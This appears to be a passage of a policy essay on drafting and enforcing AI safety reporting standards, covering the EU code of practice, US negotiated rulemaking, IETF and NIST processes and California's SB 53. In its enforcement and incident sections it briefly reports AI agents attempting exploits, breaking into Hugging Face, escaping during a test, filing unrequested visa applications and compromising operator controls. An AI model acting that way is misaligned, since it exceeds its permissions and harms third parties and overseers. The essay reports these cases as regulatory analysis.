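Two lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, a firm with many technology clients, put industry's case in an article for IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. They pointed out that developers, who were meant to follow the code and understood the technology best, made up only about 4% of participants. They found the chairs too academic. They also worried that other participants would "hijack the process" to add requirements the Act did not contain, such as third-party audits and identity checks on customers, both of which had appeared in the AI Office's own consultation.

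CSIS gives the same 4% figure, so the number is sound, but it is weak evidence that developers went unheard. Four per cent of 1,000 participants is 40 people. The chairs responsible for the safety chapter said, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they had assumed only five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. Forty people are enough to represent 15 companies. Another 21% of participants came from the rest of industry, and more than two-thirds were academics or individual experts. That leaves about a tenth at most for civil society and everyone else.

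The complaint about academic chairs has more merit, since few of the thirteen had ever been responsible for releasing a model. Some did have experience with practical testing, though. Campos notes that one vice-chair had co-founded the UK's AI safety institute and another had joined it very early.

MediaLaws makes the opposite complaint. Developers met the chairs in workshops to which civil society, academics and affected people were not invited. No participant other than the thirteen chairs helped write the text. The tight schedule favoured organisations with staff to spare over people who could not give up whole working days, such as single parents. After criticism of the third draft, drafting paused, the organisers consulted developers again, and the next version participants saw was the final one.

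The Commission openly announced that developers would have privileged access. MediaLaws argues that this went against Article 56, which it quotes as requiring the "involvement of all interested parties". But that phrase is not in the article it reprints, which only tells the AI Office to aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's needs and interests. The lawyers at IAPP are right that the Act lets developers "participate" and others "support". The unequal access was therefore probably lawful, but not necessarily wise, because a nonprofit that has three minutes to speak, if the organisers select it, will reasonably suspect that the real negotiation is happening elsewhere. In November 2024, CSIS predicted that the most candid exchanges would take place in the developers' workshops.

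### Did the text get weaker?

One way to check is to follow a single duty through the drafts. Article 56 called for companies to report to the AI Office on how they were carrying out the code, using KPIs to measure their progress where appropriate. A KPI might be the share of serious incidents that a company reported on time.

| Version | What it had on KPIs |
|---|---|
| First draft | None yet, but the drafters promised them for later versions |
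| Second draft | Preliminary examples |
| Third draft | None, and a warning not to expect any in the final code |
| Final code | None |

In the third draft, the drafters said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. According to MediaLaws, when the Commission assessed the final code on 1 August 2025, it accepted the omission of KPIs because the rules were new and the companies varied in capacity. It encouraged the companies to consider developing KPIs later. Signatories still have to report, but the AI Office has no agreed measure for comparing one company's progress with another's.

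This weakened the code, but there is a respectable argument for it. One of the drafters' stated principles was to avoid unnecessary proxy measures, which companies can satisfy without becoming safer. For example, a company with a target for reporting incidents on time could meet it by classifying fewer events as incidents. Campos, who admires the code, likes that it sets broad goals and makes the detailed measures serve them, because this leaves companies less room to game the measures.

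The timing also complicates the accusation that developers got the KPIs removed in private. The KPIs disappeared between December and March, before the extra consultations that followed the third draft. Developers could have objected at their workshops in January, but academics could also have objected in writing. If the chairs had published a reply to each substantial comment, as ANSI's rules would require, outsiders could see who had asked for the change and why the chairs had agreed.

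The requirement to publish safety reports also narrowed between the first draft and the final code. CSIS noted at the time that the first draft suggested developers publish both their safety framework and their report on each model. Under the final code, developers send the full versions to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Campos welcomed a new requirement to estimate how likely serious harm is, but expected companies to leave the estimates out of the public summaries to avoid bad publicity.

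The incident reporting requirements, by contrast, became stronger. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), a law firm's summary, mentions only "serious incident reporting procedures", whereas the final code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days. The text therefore did not weaken in every respect. Companies accepted more exact duties towards the regulator, while the public and anyone hoping to compare companies got less than the early drafts had offered. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had pressed hardest on trade secrets and publicity, but cautious drafters might also have chosen it by themselves.

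The third draft had 18 commitments and the final code has 12, but comparing these counts is a poor way to settle the matter because drafters can merge two commitments without changing what a company has to do.

### Who signed

Most leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It did not remain "a piece of paper" with few users, which the lawyers had feared might happen.

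Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still requires Meta to evaluate its most capable models and report serious incidents. Campos expected Meta to look for favourable readings of the law and the AI Office to increase the pressure gradually.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected to other parts of the code, especially the copyright provisions, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties those parts cover. If the code had been a single document, xAI might have rejected the safety commitments too over copyright. A convener that has to cover several subjects should therefore put them in separate chapters, though this also lets companies sign only the parts they like.

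Signing had few consequences at first, because the Commission could not enforce these duties for another year. Campos guessed that companies would have to fulfil about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. OpenAI did not publish an account of how its practices matched the code until late July 2026, a few days before enforcement began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

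### The code since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can restrict the sale of models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That month, it used its new powers to require leading developers to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

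A dispute about incident reporting followed in September. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploits. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had sent the AI Office no formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI had also not reported that its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

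Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv's headline treats the missing report as a breach of EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The code's drafting process, with a thousand participants and four drafts, had not settled the basic question of which incidents must be reported, partly because the code's definition comes from the Act and the drafters could not change it.

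OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the AI Office documents after the summer's break-ins. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes such cases.

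By November the Commission was asking the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Investigators always have follow-up questions, so the requests alone don't show that the code failed. But the number of incidents is about the simplest fact a reporting system can supply, and the regulator still had to ask for it more than a year after the companies had signed.

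Uuk also describes an open letter in which three nonprofits and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. A common form would not fix this by itself, because officials also need the staff and access to check the answers.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

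*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded complaints in October that enforcement was too slow and under-resourced. The chairs of the safety chapter had anticipated this problem. When they published the code in July 2025, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for a separate team to follow developments at the frontier. They also wanted the code reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

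### Process design and European politics

The code was completed mainly because the process let thirteen independent experts write it, and they produced a detailed text. It would almost certainly have failed if any of the 1,000 participants could have vetoed it. Another regulator could also let independent experts write its standards.

The resentment over access also came from the design and could have been avoided. Developers need somewhere to discuss what a test costs or why a deadline is impractical, and they will say more without competitors' lawyers and campaigners listening. But the AI Office could have offered nonprofits and independent testers the same number of workshops with the chairs. It could also have let two or three of them observe the developers' sessions under confidentiality agreements. Either would have added little to the cost of a year-long process for 1,000 people.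 Minutes are a weaker safeguard because readers can't ask a developer to justify a claim afterward.

Other problems had political causes. Lawmakers had added the rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act late, and MediaLaws argues that they left much of the detail to the code because they had no time to agree on it. The drafters therefore inherited disputes, including the one over copyright, that a narrower process on test reports would not face. The legal deadline came from the same compromise. MediaLaws also objects that some chairs were not EU citizens or affiliated with EU institutions. That objection concerns who should shape European law and has little bearing on whether independent chairs are a good idea.

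The pace of enforcement is political too. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but kept to its timetable for general-purpose models. Developers watching those decisions had reason to wonder how strictly the Commission would apply the code, however well written it was.

The high number of signatures is probably due more to the law than to the drafting procedure. Companies that wanted to sell models in Europe would face the Act's duties whether they signed or not, and the code gave them a relatively predictable way to comply. No such law supported NTIA's code for mobile apps, which few of its drafters adopted. A US agency that copied the European working groups, chairs and drafts without a reporting law could still produce a good text, but far fewer developers would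 probably use it.

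## Trading inclusiveness against speed

Thirteen experts took a little over eleven months to write the EU's code of practice. A convener that included more drafters would probably need longer, and one in a hurry would be tempted to leave people out. Delay is also a problem because developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Between June and early December 2026, outside testers published findings on three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) without a common reporting standard.

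### How to measure them

Inclusiveness depends on whose objections can change the text. The convener can measure this by logging every substantial objection, the interest category it came from and what the drafters did about it. If developers' objections led to 40 changes and nonprofits' objections led to none, the process was not inclusive, even if 100 nonprofits attended. Participants can distort the count by asking for trivial edits or making demands nobody could accept. Someone outside the drafting group should therefore read a sample of the rejected objections and judge whether the drafters had good reasons.

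Speed is the number of months until a version of the standard is complete enough for a developer to use in reporting a real test. Counting from the public announcement is fairer than counting from the first meeting, because a convener could spend half a year arguing about the scope in private before that meeting. The figure should come with a note of how long the preparations took.

### An invented example

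A simple model can show how inclusiveness and speed conflict. Its numbers are invented, so only the general pattern matters. Suppose *n* people draft the text. Drafting takes four months, plus 0.2 of a month (about six days) of discussion for each drafter. But more drafters catch more defects, such as a missing field, and the defects they miss take 40/*n* months to repair later.

Total cost = 4 + 0.2*n* + 40/*n*

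| Drafters | Delay | Missed defects | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 14.8 |

Adding one drafter to a group of *n* increases the delay by 0.2 and reduces missed defects by about 40/*n*². These effects balance when *n*² is 200, so the total of delay and missed defects is lowest, at about 9.7, with about 14 drafters. The exact number hardly matters, since the total is 10.0 with either 10 or 20 drafters. A group of 16, with two people from each of the eight interest categories, would also have a total of 9.7.

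Now suppose most people send written comments instead of coming to drafting meetings, so that each participant adds only 0.05 of a month on average. The best number of participants rises to about 28, and the cost falls to about 6.8. Most of that reduction comes from the smaller delay per participant, since the cost would have fallen to 7.6 even if the convener had kept the group at 14. With 100 participants the cost would be 9.4, still slightly less than for the best group of drafters in the first version. A convener can therefore ease the trade-off by changing how people take part.

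The example overstates what commenters contribute by assuming that they catch as many defects as drafters do. It also ignores differences between people, although ten engineers from one company would probably miss the same things. And it assumes that delay depends only on the number of people, when two fierce competitors may need longer to agree than 20 people who want roughly the same thing.

Its biggest omission is legitimacy. People who had no say in the standard may refuse to use it, lobby against it or sue. Suppose that leaving out nonprofits creates a 10% chance of a dispute that delays the standard by six months. The expected delay is 0.6 months. Expanding the group from 14 drafters to 20 would add only about 0.3 months, so even a modest risk of later resistance would justify the larger group.

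### Negotiated rules in the United States

Some of the best evidence on whether early bargaining saves time comes from negotiated rulemaking, in which a US agency sets up a committee of companies, campaign groups and its own staff to agree on a proposed rule. If the committee agrees, the agency normally publishes the text for ordinary public comment. The law suggests a maximum of 25 members, and consensus means unanimity unless the members unanimously choose a looser test. Supporters expected the procedure to save time and prevent lawsuits, since people seldom sue over a rule they have accepted.

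Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both promises against the 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed by the end of 1996. The rules took an average of 835 days (median 651) from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one party walked out of the negotiation.

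The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had negotiated more rules than any other agency, so Coglianese used it for comparisons:

| | Average time | Challenged in court |
|---|---|---|
| 12 negotiated EPA rules | 1,013 days | 50% |
| Other EPA rules | 1,108 days, for a group of its more substantial rules | 26% of all rules, or 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

The difference in time is about three months. An earlier study found a saving of eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules. That saving disappeared when Coglianese added three EPA negotiations that were still unfinished.

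The lawsuit figures surprised people because officials and scholars had long repeated that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court. Coglianese traced the claim to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. Twelve negotiated rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each had an ordinary 35% risk, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. The figures are much harder to reconcile with a government report's claim that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%, because six or more challenges would then happen only about one time in 50.

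Philip Harter, the lawyer who turned the idea into a working procedure in 1982, rejected these findings. *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001) summarises his three objections: the study measured time wrongly, it ignored differences between lawsuits, and negotiated rules were better anyway.

Harter had a point about one of the 12 rules, the EPA's rule on leaks from chemical equipment, which took five years partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the meantime. Without that rule, the average falls to 940 days and the saving grows to about five and a half months. However, new laws delay ordinary rules too. The comparison also favours negotiation, because Coglianese timed negotiated rules from the public notice, while the figure for other rules includes earlier internal work. For the four rules that both studies covered, the two methods gave results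 about four months apart. Allowing for that would remove most of the five-and-a-half-month saving.

An inclusive process does not always prevent lawsuits, as the EPA's negotiated rule on cleaner petrol shows. Car makers, oil companies, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups reached what one trade report called a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". Within ten days of the final rule's publication, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute, which had been on the negotiating committee, sued because the EPA planned to publish data on individual refiners. A trade association for tank truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable for the quality of fuel they carried. The EPA settled both cases by agreeing to revise the rule. An AI reporting standard could easily cause similar disputes over confidential results or with a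 group that nobody had thought to invite.

Harter's claim that negotiation produces better rules is harder to test. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, consider it a better reply than disputing the numbers. Although Schuck had proposed this kind of bargaining in 1979, he and Kochevar conclude that nobody has thoroughly refuted Coglianese's main criticisms. They do think his samples may be too small and too dependent on the EPA. In their view, an agency that negotiates spends time and money to get somewhat better information, more satisfied participants and more trust. One study they cite found that participants in negotiations used nearly twice as much of their available resources as participants in ordinary rulemaking.

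The evidence on satisfaction comes from interviews with participants in EPA rulemakings. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports that businesses, environmental groups and officials all viewed negotiated rules more favourably than their counterparts viewed ordinary ones. Two-thirds of the negotiators thought they had substantially affected the outcome. Smaller and poorer groups found it harder to decide whether to take part and bore a disproportionate share of the costs, but richer participants did not seem to gain undue influence. The EPA, which ran the negotiations, supported the research.

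Freeman and Langbein define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it. This kind of legitimacy is valuable, and the invented cost model leaves it out. But it doesn't show how the tank truck companies felt. Coglianese likewise objected that a process can satisfy every participant and still serve the public badly. A convener should therefore ask both participants and people who stayed away whether they would accept the standard.

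US agencies now rarely negotiate rules. In the 1990s, they created about seven negotiating committees a year. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 announcements of new negotiations between December 2007 and April 2013, 11 of which Congress had required. One likely reason for the decline is the upfront cost. Another is that in 1995 the government closed the advisory body that had promoted the procedure, and did not revive it until 2010.

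### Delay in internet standards

Competing commercial interests can slow a group down even if it doesn't grow. Simcoe measured this at the IETF, the internet standards organisation, in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), an early version of a 2012 *American Economic Review* article. He analysed 2,601 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was becoming commercial.

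The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others only as information or experiments. Both kinds go through the same process, but only standards carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over the others. Simcoe therefore used the other documents as a comparison group. Standards took 774 days on average, about six months longer than the 595 days for the other documents.

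He measured commercial interest with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, his name for the share of email addresses on a group's mailing list that belonged to commercial domains. Each extra percentage point added about 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard, compared with documents that nobody had much reason to dispute. Commercial participation grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which works out at about eight months of extra delay. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies had the most to gain.

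Simcoe regards some delay as useful, because proposals improve while people argue about them. In his theory, the arguing goes on too long if participants benefit from having their own proposal win and have no easy way to compensate the losers. He also found that standards with academic or nonprofit authors took three to six months longer. He suggests this is because such authors work on only one or two standards, so they can't offer a concession on one in return for help with another.

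An AI reporting standard might cause less conflict, since it doesn't decide which products work together. But developers would still prefer a form that matches their existing reports and makes them look good in comparisons. The convener can lower the stakes by letting each developer keep its own software, as long as that software can export the agreed fields. This would probably save more time than removing a few academics from the group.

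### Five AI texts compared

Durations for recent work on AI range from two months to several years. The table counts from the public order, announcement or request.

| Text | Who could change it | Time to a usable version |
|---|---|---|
| US framework for testing hacking ability, 2026 | National security officials, with some companies consulted | About 2 months, but not public |
| EU code of practice | Thirteen independent experts, after several rounds of comment | Just over 11 months |
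| NIST draft on documenting AI models and data | NIST staff, after open comment | 16 months to a first draft |
| NIST draft on testing AI | NIST staff, after open comment | Only an outline after 16 months |
| European technical standards for the AI Act | Committee experts and national standards bodies | Not ready at the 23-month deadline |

The two months for the US framework cover the time from President Trump's order in June to the completion Stanciuc reported in August, not the preparations. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), the order followed months of infighting and replaced an earlier draft that had a much longer review period. In early July, officials were negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timetables and access to new models.

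NIST's two drafts belong to a project called "zero drafts", which is an attempt to be both faster and more open. A zero draft is a nearly complete text that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a standards body as a starting point. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025) announced the project on 27 March 2025 with four possible topics. The procedure has five steps:

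1. NIST asks the public which topics matter most and chooses among them.
2. It publishes an outline or concept paper for each chosen topic and collects comments.
3. It publishes a first draft.
4. It revises the draft after further comments.
5. It submits the result to a standards body, which starts its own consensus process.

NIST chose two topics, documentation and testing. It asked for comments on the testing outline by 12 September 2025 (NIST, 2025). The first full text on documentation came out in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. When NIST updated its project page at the end of July, the testing draft was still an outline.

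NIST acknowledges that standards bodies will probably change the drafts further. If NIST submits the documentation text in early 2027, and NIST's preparation halves the three years an ISO standard usually takes, the standard will appear in mid-2028, more than three years after the launch. NIST doesn't claim to have proved that the method is faster. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the official who leads the work, ends with the hope of seeing "whether this process can speed up and broaden standards development". But developers can already use the July draft without waiting for the standards body.

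In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards committee to write standards on subjects from risk management to cybersecurity by April 2025. The committee missed the deadline, leaving companies facing legal duties without the standards that would explain them. The EU later postponed its rules for some high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

These five texts differ too much in subject and legal force for a precise comparison. Still, the EU code took less time to produce than NIST's first draft, even though it covered more contentious subjects and drew comments from hundreds of people. The code had a legal deadline, a threat of imposed rules and thirteen people whose job was to write it. NIST had no such deadline, and its template had to suit every kind of AI model. An open process isn't always slow, and a convener can save time in several ways without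 excluding people.

### Ways to save time, and their price

**A small drafting group with open comment** is the arrangement in the second half of the invented example. Its drawback is that commenters depend on the drafters to take them seriously. Written replies would help, and five staff could answer 350 commenters in a week if each reply took half an hour. Long submissions would need more time, but many comments make the same point and could share a reply.

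The regulator can issue an interim standard while people are still arguing about a better one. The IETF does something similar with experimental documents. Simcoe gives the example of a proposal for managing network congestion, which the IETF published, without endorsing it, so that engineers could try it. Its ideas later came back as a candidate for a standard. A poor first version may become permanent, because developers build software around it and anyone who benefits from a mistake will resist correcting it. A fixed revision date reduces this risk. To keep results comparable after a revision, developers should report any changed field in both the old and the new way for one round.

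The charter can state what happens if the group fails to agree by the deadline. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, by Farrell and Simcoe, offers some theoretical support for this. It examines disputes in which each side refuses to compromise and waits for the other to give up. In such disputes, letting a neutral outsider break the deadlock can work better than waiting or choosing at random, even if the outsider doesn't know which proposal is best.

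A default also gives whichever side prefers it a reason to stall. If the regulator's fallback form requires developers to publish every bad result, nonprofits can get what they want by waiting for the deadline, and developers can do the same if it doesn't. The regulator could address this by asking each side for a final text and choosing one without changing it, which would give both sides a reason to propose something reasonable.

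Version one could have a narrow scope, covering only the report on a single safety test and leaving incidents for later. Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties whose interests are clear. Their example of failure is a 2002 US negotiation on school standards, in which Congress wanted to include groups as different as test publishers and the representatives of homeless children. Four nonprofits and a parent sued over the committee's membership.

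However, a narrow agenda gives participants less to trade. A developer might agree to the tedious work of reporting testers' hours in return for more time to report incidents, but that trade is impossible if incidents are off the agenda. Participants may also never return to the subjects they postpone, so the charter should list those subjects and set a date for starting on each.

An IETF draft expires after six months if nobody revises it, which clears away abandoned proposals. The same rule would suit proposals to add new fields to the reporting standard. Applying it to the standard itself would be riskier, because a participant who dislikes the text could end it by blocking its renewal. A safer rule would require a review by a certain date but keep the old version in force until the regulator replaces it. Frequent reviews are expensive for small organisations, which have to send someone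 each time.

**Pilots on past reports.** The regulator can save time by trying the form on finished tests instead of waiting for new ones. If two people each spend three hours on each of 20 past tests, the pilot takes 120 hours, and four people could complete it in a week. Old records contain only what the testers chose to keep, so a blank could mean either that the question is bad or that the records are poor. Past tests also can't show whether the form will suit next year's methods. The regulator should choose the 20 tests at random, because developers may offer their tidiest ones if they do the choosing.

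### A nine-month timetable

A regulator could combine these devices to get from a charter to version one in nine months. The plan assumes 16 drafters, two from each interest category, and an independent chair without a vote. Developers would hold four of the seats.

| Month | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator | Publishes the charter, including the scope, voting rule and fallback form; appoints the chair and drafters; pays small organisations for their time |
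| 2 | Drafters | Agree on definitions and adapt existing templates into a first draft |
| 3 | Testers and users of reports | Fill in the form for 20 past tests; the drafters then rewrite questions that caused confusion |
| 4 and 5 | Anyone | Comments on the draft for 60 days, while the regulator's staff sort the objections |
| 6 | Drafters | Revise the text and publish their replies |
| 7 | Drafters, then the regulator | Vote, with 11 of the 16 needed to approve; the regulator settles anything still in dispute |
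| 8 | Anyone, and a few developers | Comment on the changes for 30 days; developers try the changed fields on current tests |
| 9 | Regulator | Corrects errors and publishes version one with a revision date |

The two comment periods match those the Paperwork Reduction Act requires of US federal agencies. An agency could send the form to the White House budget office at the start of month 8 and would normally get a decision within 60 days, just in time for publication. A substantial change in month 9 could require another round of comments, so the drafters have to settle the difficult questions by month 7.

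The schedule starts with the charter, so the regulator must collect nominations and find money for small organisations beforehand. The EPA's experience suggests allowing about four months for this. A regulator starting from scratch should therefore expect the whole process to take just over a year.

Nine months would still be unusually fast. Only three of the 35 negotiated rules in Coglianese's study took so little time. Those rules were legally binding, though, and their committees normally needed unanimity. Version one would be an interim form, with a two-thirds vote and a fallback. The EU's code is a closer precedent. The AI Office had about nine months between its call for participants and the legal deadline, which the drafters missed by ten weeks. If version one slipped by the same proportion, it would take a little over 11 months.

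Delays are most likely in month 7, when nobody can postpone disagreements further. If the drafters agree on eight fields but not on the other two, the regulator should publish the eight on time, use the fallback wording for the other two and mark them for the first revision. The disputed fields will probably include one that records whether a developer published its bad results.

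## From an agreed text to a standard in use

After the regulator publishes version one of a reporting standard, developers can still ignore it. A text can gain force by five main routes.

| Route | Why a developer would follow the standard | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | To protect its reputation, or to head off a stricter law | Criticism, and perhaps a claim that it misled the public |
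| Condition of purchasing or access | To win government contracts, or to use government computing or classified tests | It loses the contract or the access |
| Reference in a law | The law tells it to use the text, or to explain how it has taken the text into account | A penalty, if the law is specific enough |
| Presumption of compliance | Following the text is the easiest way to satisfy a broader legal duty | It has to prove compliance another way |
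| Direct regulation | The fields are part of the law | An order or a fine |

A voluntary pledge can be set up quickly because nobody has to pass a law. The OECD's reporting framework for the G7 countries' code of conduct works this way. The number of companies that file under such a scheme is weak evidence of success, since those with the least to hide are the most likely to volunteer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break public promises, but a company can avoid that risk by promising nothing. Legal deadlines seem to push companies to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

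California already attaches conditions to the AI it buys. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites a 2023 order that led to purchasing guidelines and a March 2026 order that told officials to protect civil rights and privacy when buying AI. The state could also require a safety test report in the agreed format. That would affect only developers that want to sell to the state, and an agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to stop using it over a missing report.

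SB 53, California's frontier AI law, makes a weak legal reference to standards. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they have incorporated national standards, international standards and industry best practices (Governor of California, 2025). A developer that promises in its framework to use a reporting standard can be penalized up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the promise (Kodama and Chen). But it can later remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

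The EU's code of practice works much like a presumption of compliance. Commission guidelines suggest that developers that have not signed the code compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, so Meta, which refused to sign, may still have to study it closely. Kodama and Chen add that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

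Direct regulation gives everybody the clearest duty, but the penalty has to be large enough for companies to notice. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million.

### Whether force makes a text vaguer

The more a text could cost a company, the harder the company will bargain over it, and a vague phrase is often the easiest way to end the argument. The history of SB 53 supports this objection to binding standards. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53 in 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 as well. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the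 committee had passed the bill by ten votes to none, and that its supporters then narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped audits that would have started in 2030. The final law requires summaries of test results but prescribes no standard for writing them.

A text without legal backing may go unused, as NTIA's code for mobile apps largely did. Legal backing also doesn't always make a text vague. The incident deadlines in the EU code became more exact during drafting, even though a law with large fines backed them.

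A developer benefits from a vague word such as "relevant" if it decides which results qualify, but it has a reason to ask for a precise definition in advance if a regulator decides and can impose a fine. Giving the regulator the final say on unclear terms could therefore lead to a clearer text, though this isn't guaranteed, since the meaning of "serious incident" is still disputed in Europe. The convener can also announce at the start that only fields with a factual answer will be binding, and that advice on testing methods will be optional.

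Companies' positions can change too. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after its own models broke into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had less to lose from a broader rule, because its own incident was already public and its competitors would have to report theirs.

### California's reporting channel

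SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. In AGORA's copy of the Act, a report needs only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it involved internal use of the model

This list does not include the model's version, its safeguards or the names of outside victims. The list is a minimum, so the office could probably add optional fields from a joint standard without a new law. Making those fields compulsory would probably require at least a formal regulation.

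The office has to review every report from a developer, and may review those from the public. The office or the state's attorney general can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption should encourage candour, but outsiders may see only anonymised annual totals. SB 53 doesn't require the office to tell other developers what it has learned. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes share such lessons, and that they require developers to plan repairs and then check that the repairs happened.

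A common test report could supply the material for both the public summaries that accompany a release and the confidential summaries on internal use. Large developers send the confidential summaries to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### The annual review

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of *frontier model*, *frontier developer* and *large frontier developer*. A frontier model is currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. It must also aim for simple definitions that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can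 verify.

Those aims can conflict with accuracy. For example, revenue is fairly easy to check, but a start-up with rich investors could train a very capable model while earning almost nothing. The department's report goes to the Legislature, which would have to make any change to the law. A convener could copy the fixed date and the published criteria, and also apply them to the definitions of incidents and tests.

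### Accepting federal rules instead

California can let developers follow a federal text instead of the state's own rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services first adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal text complies with California's reporting section by doing so, and breaks California law if it fails to. The office must withdraw the regulation if the federal text stops qualifying.

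Because guidance can qualify, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable in California against developers that chose to follow it, without any action by Congress. If a US agency convened a joint process and published the result as guidance, California might therefore be able to enforce a standard that the agency itself couldn't. Agreeing to this would be a risk for California, because the federal text might not require developers to report to the state, which could then be enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports.

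The voluntary incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are an obvious candidate, but they match California's SB 53 poorly. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. This definition is broader than SB 53's and would probably cover the case of an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. But it excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker, while SB 53 covers a death that results from the theft of a model's weights. The office would have difficulty calling the two equivalent unless another federal text filled that gap.

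### Detail, triage and the next law

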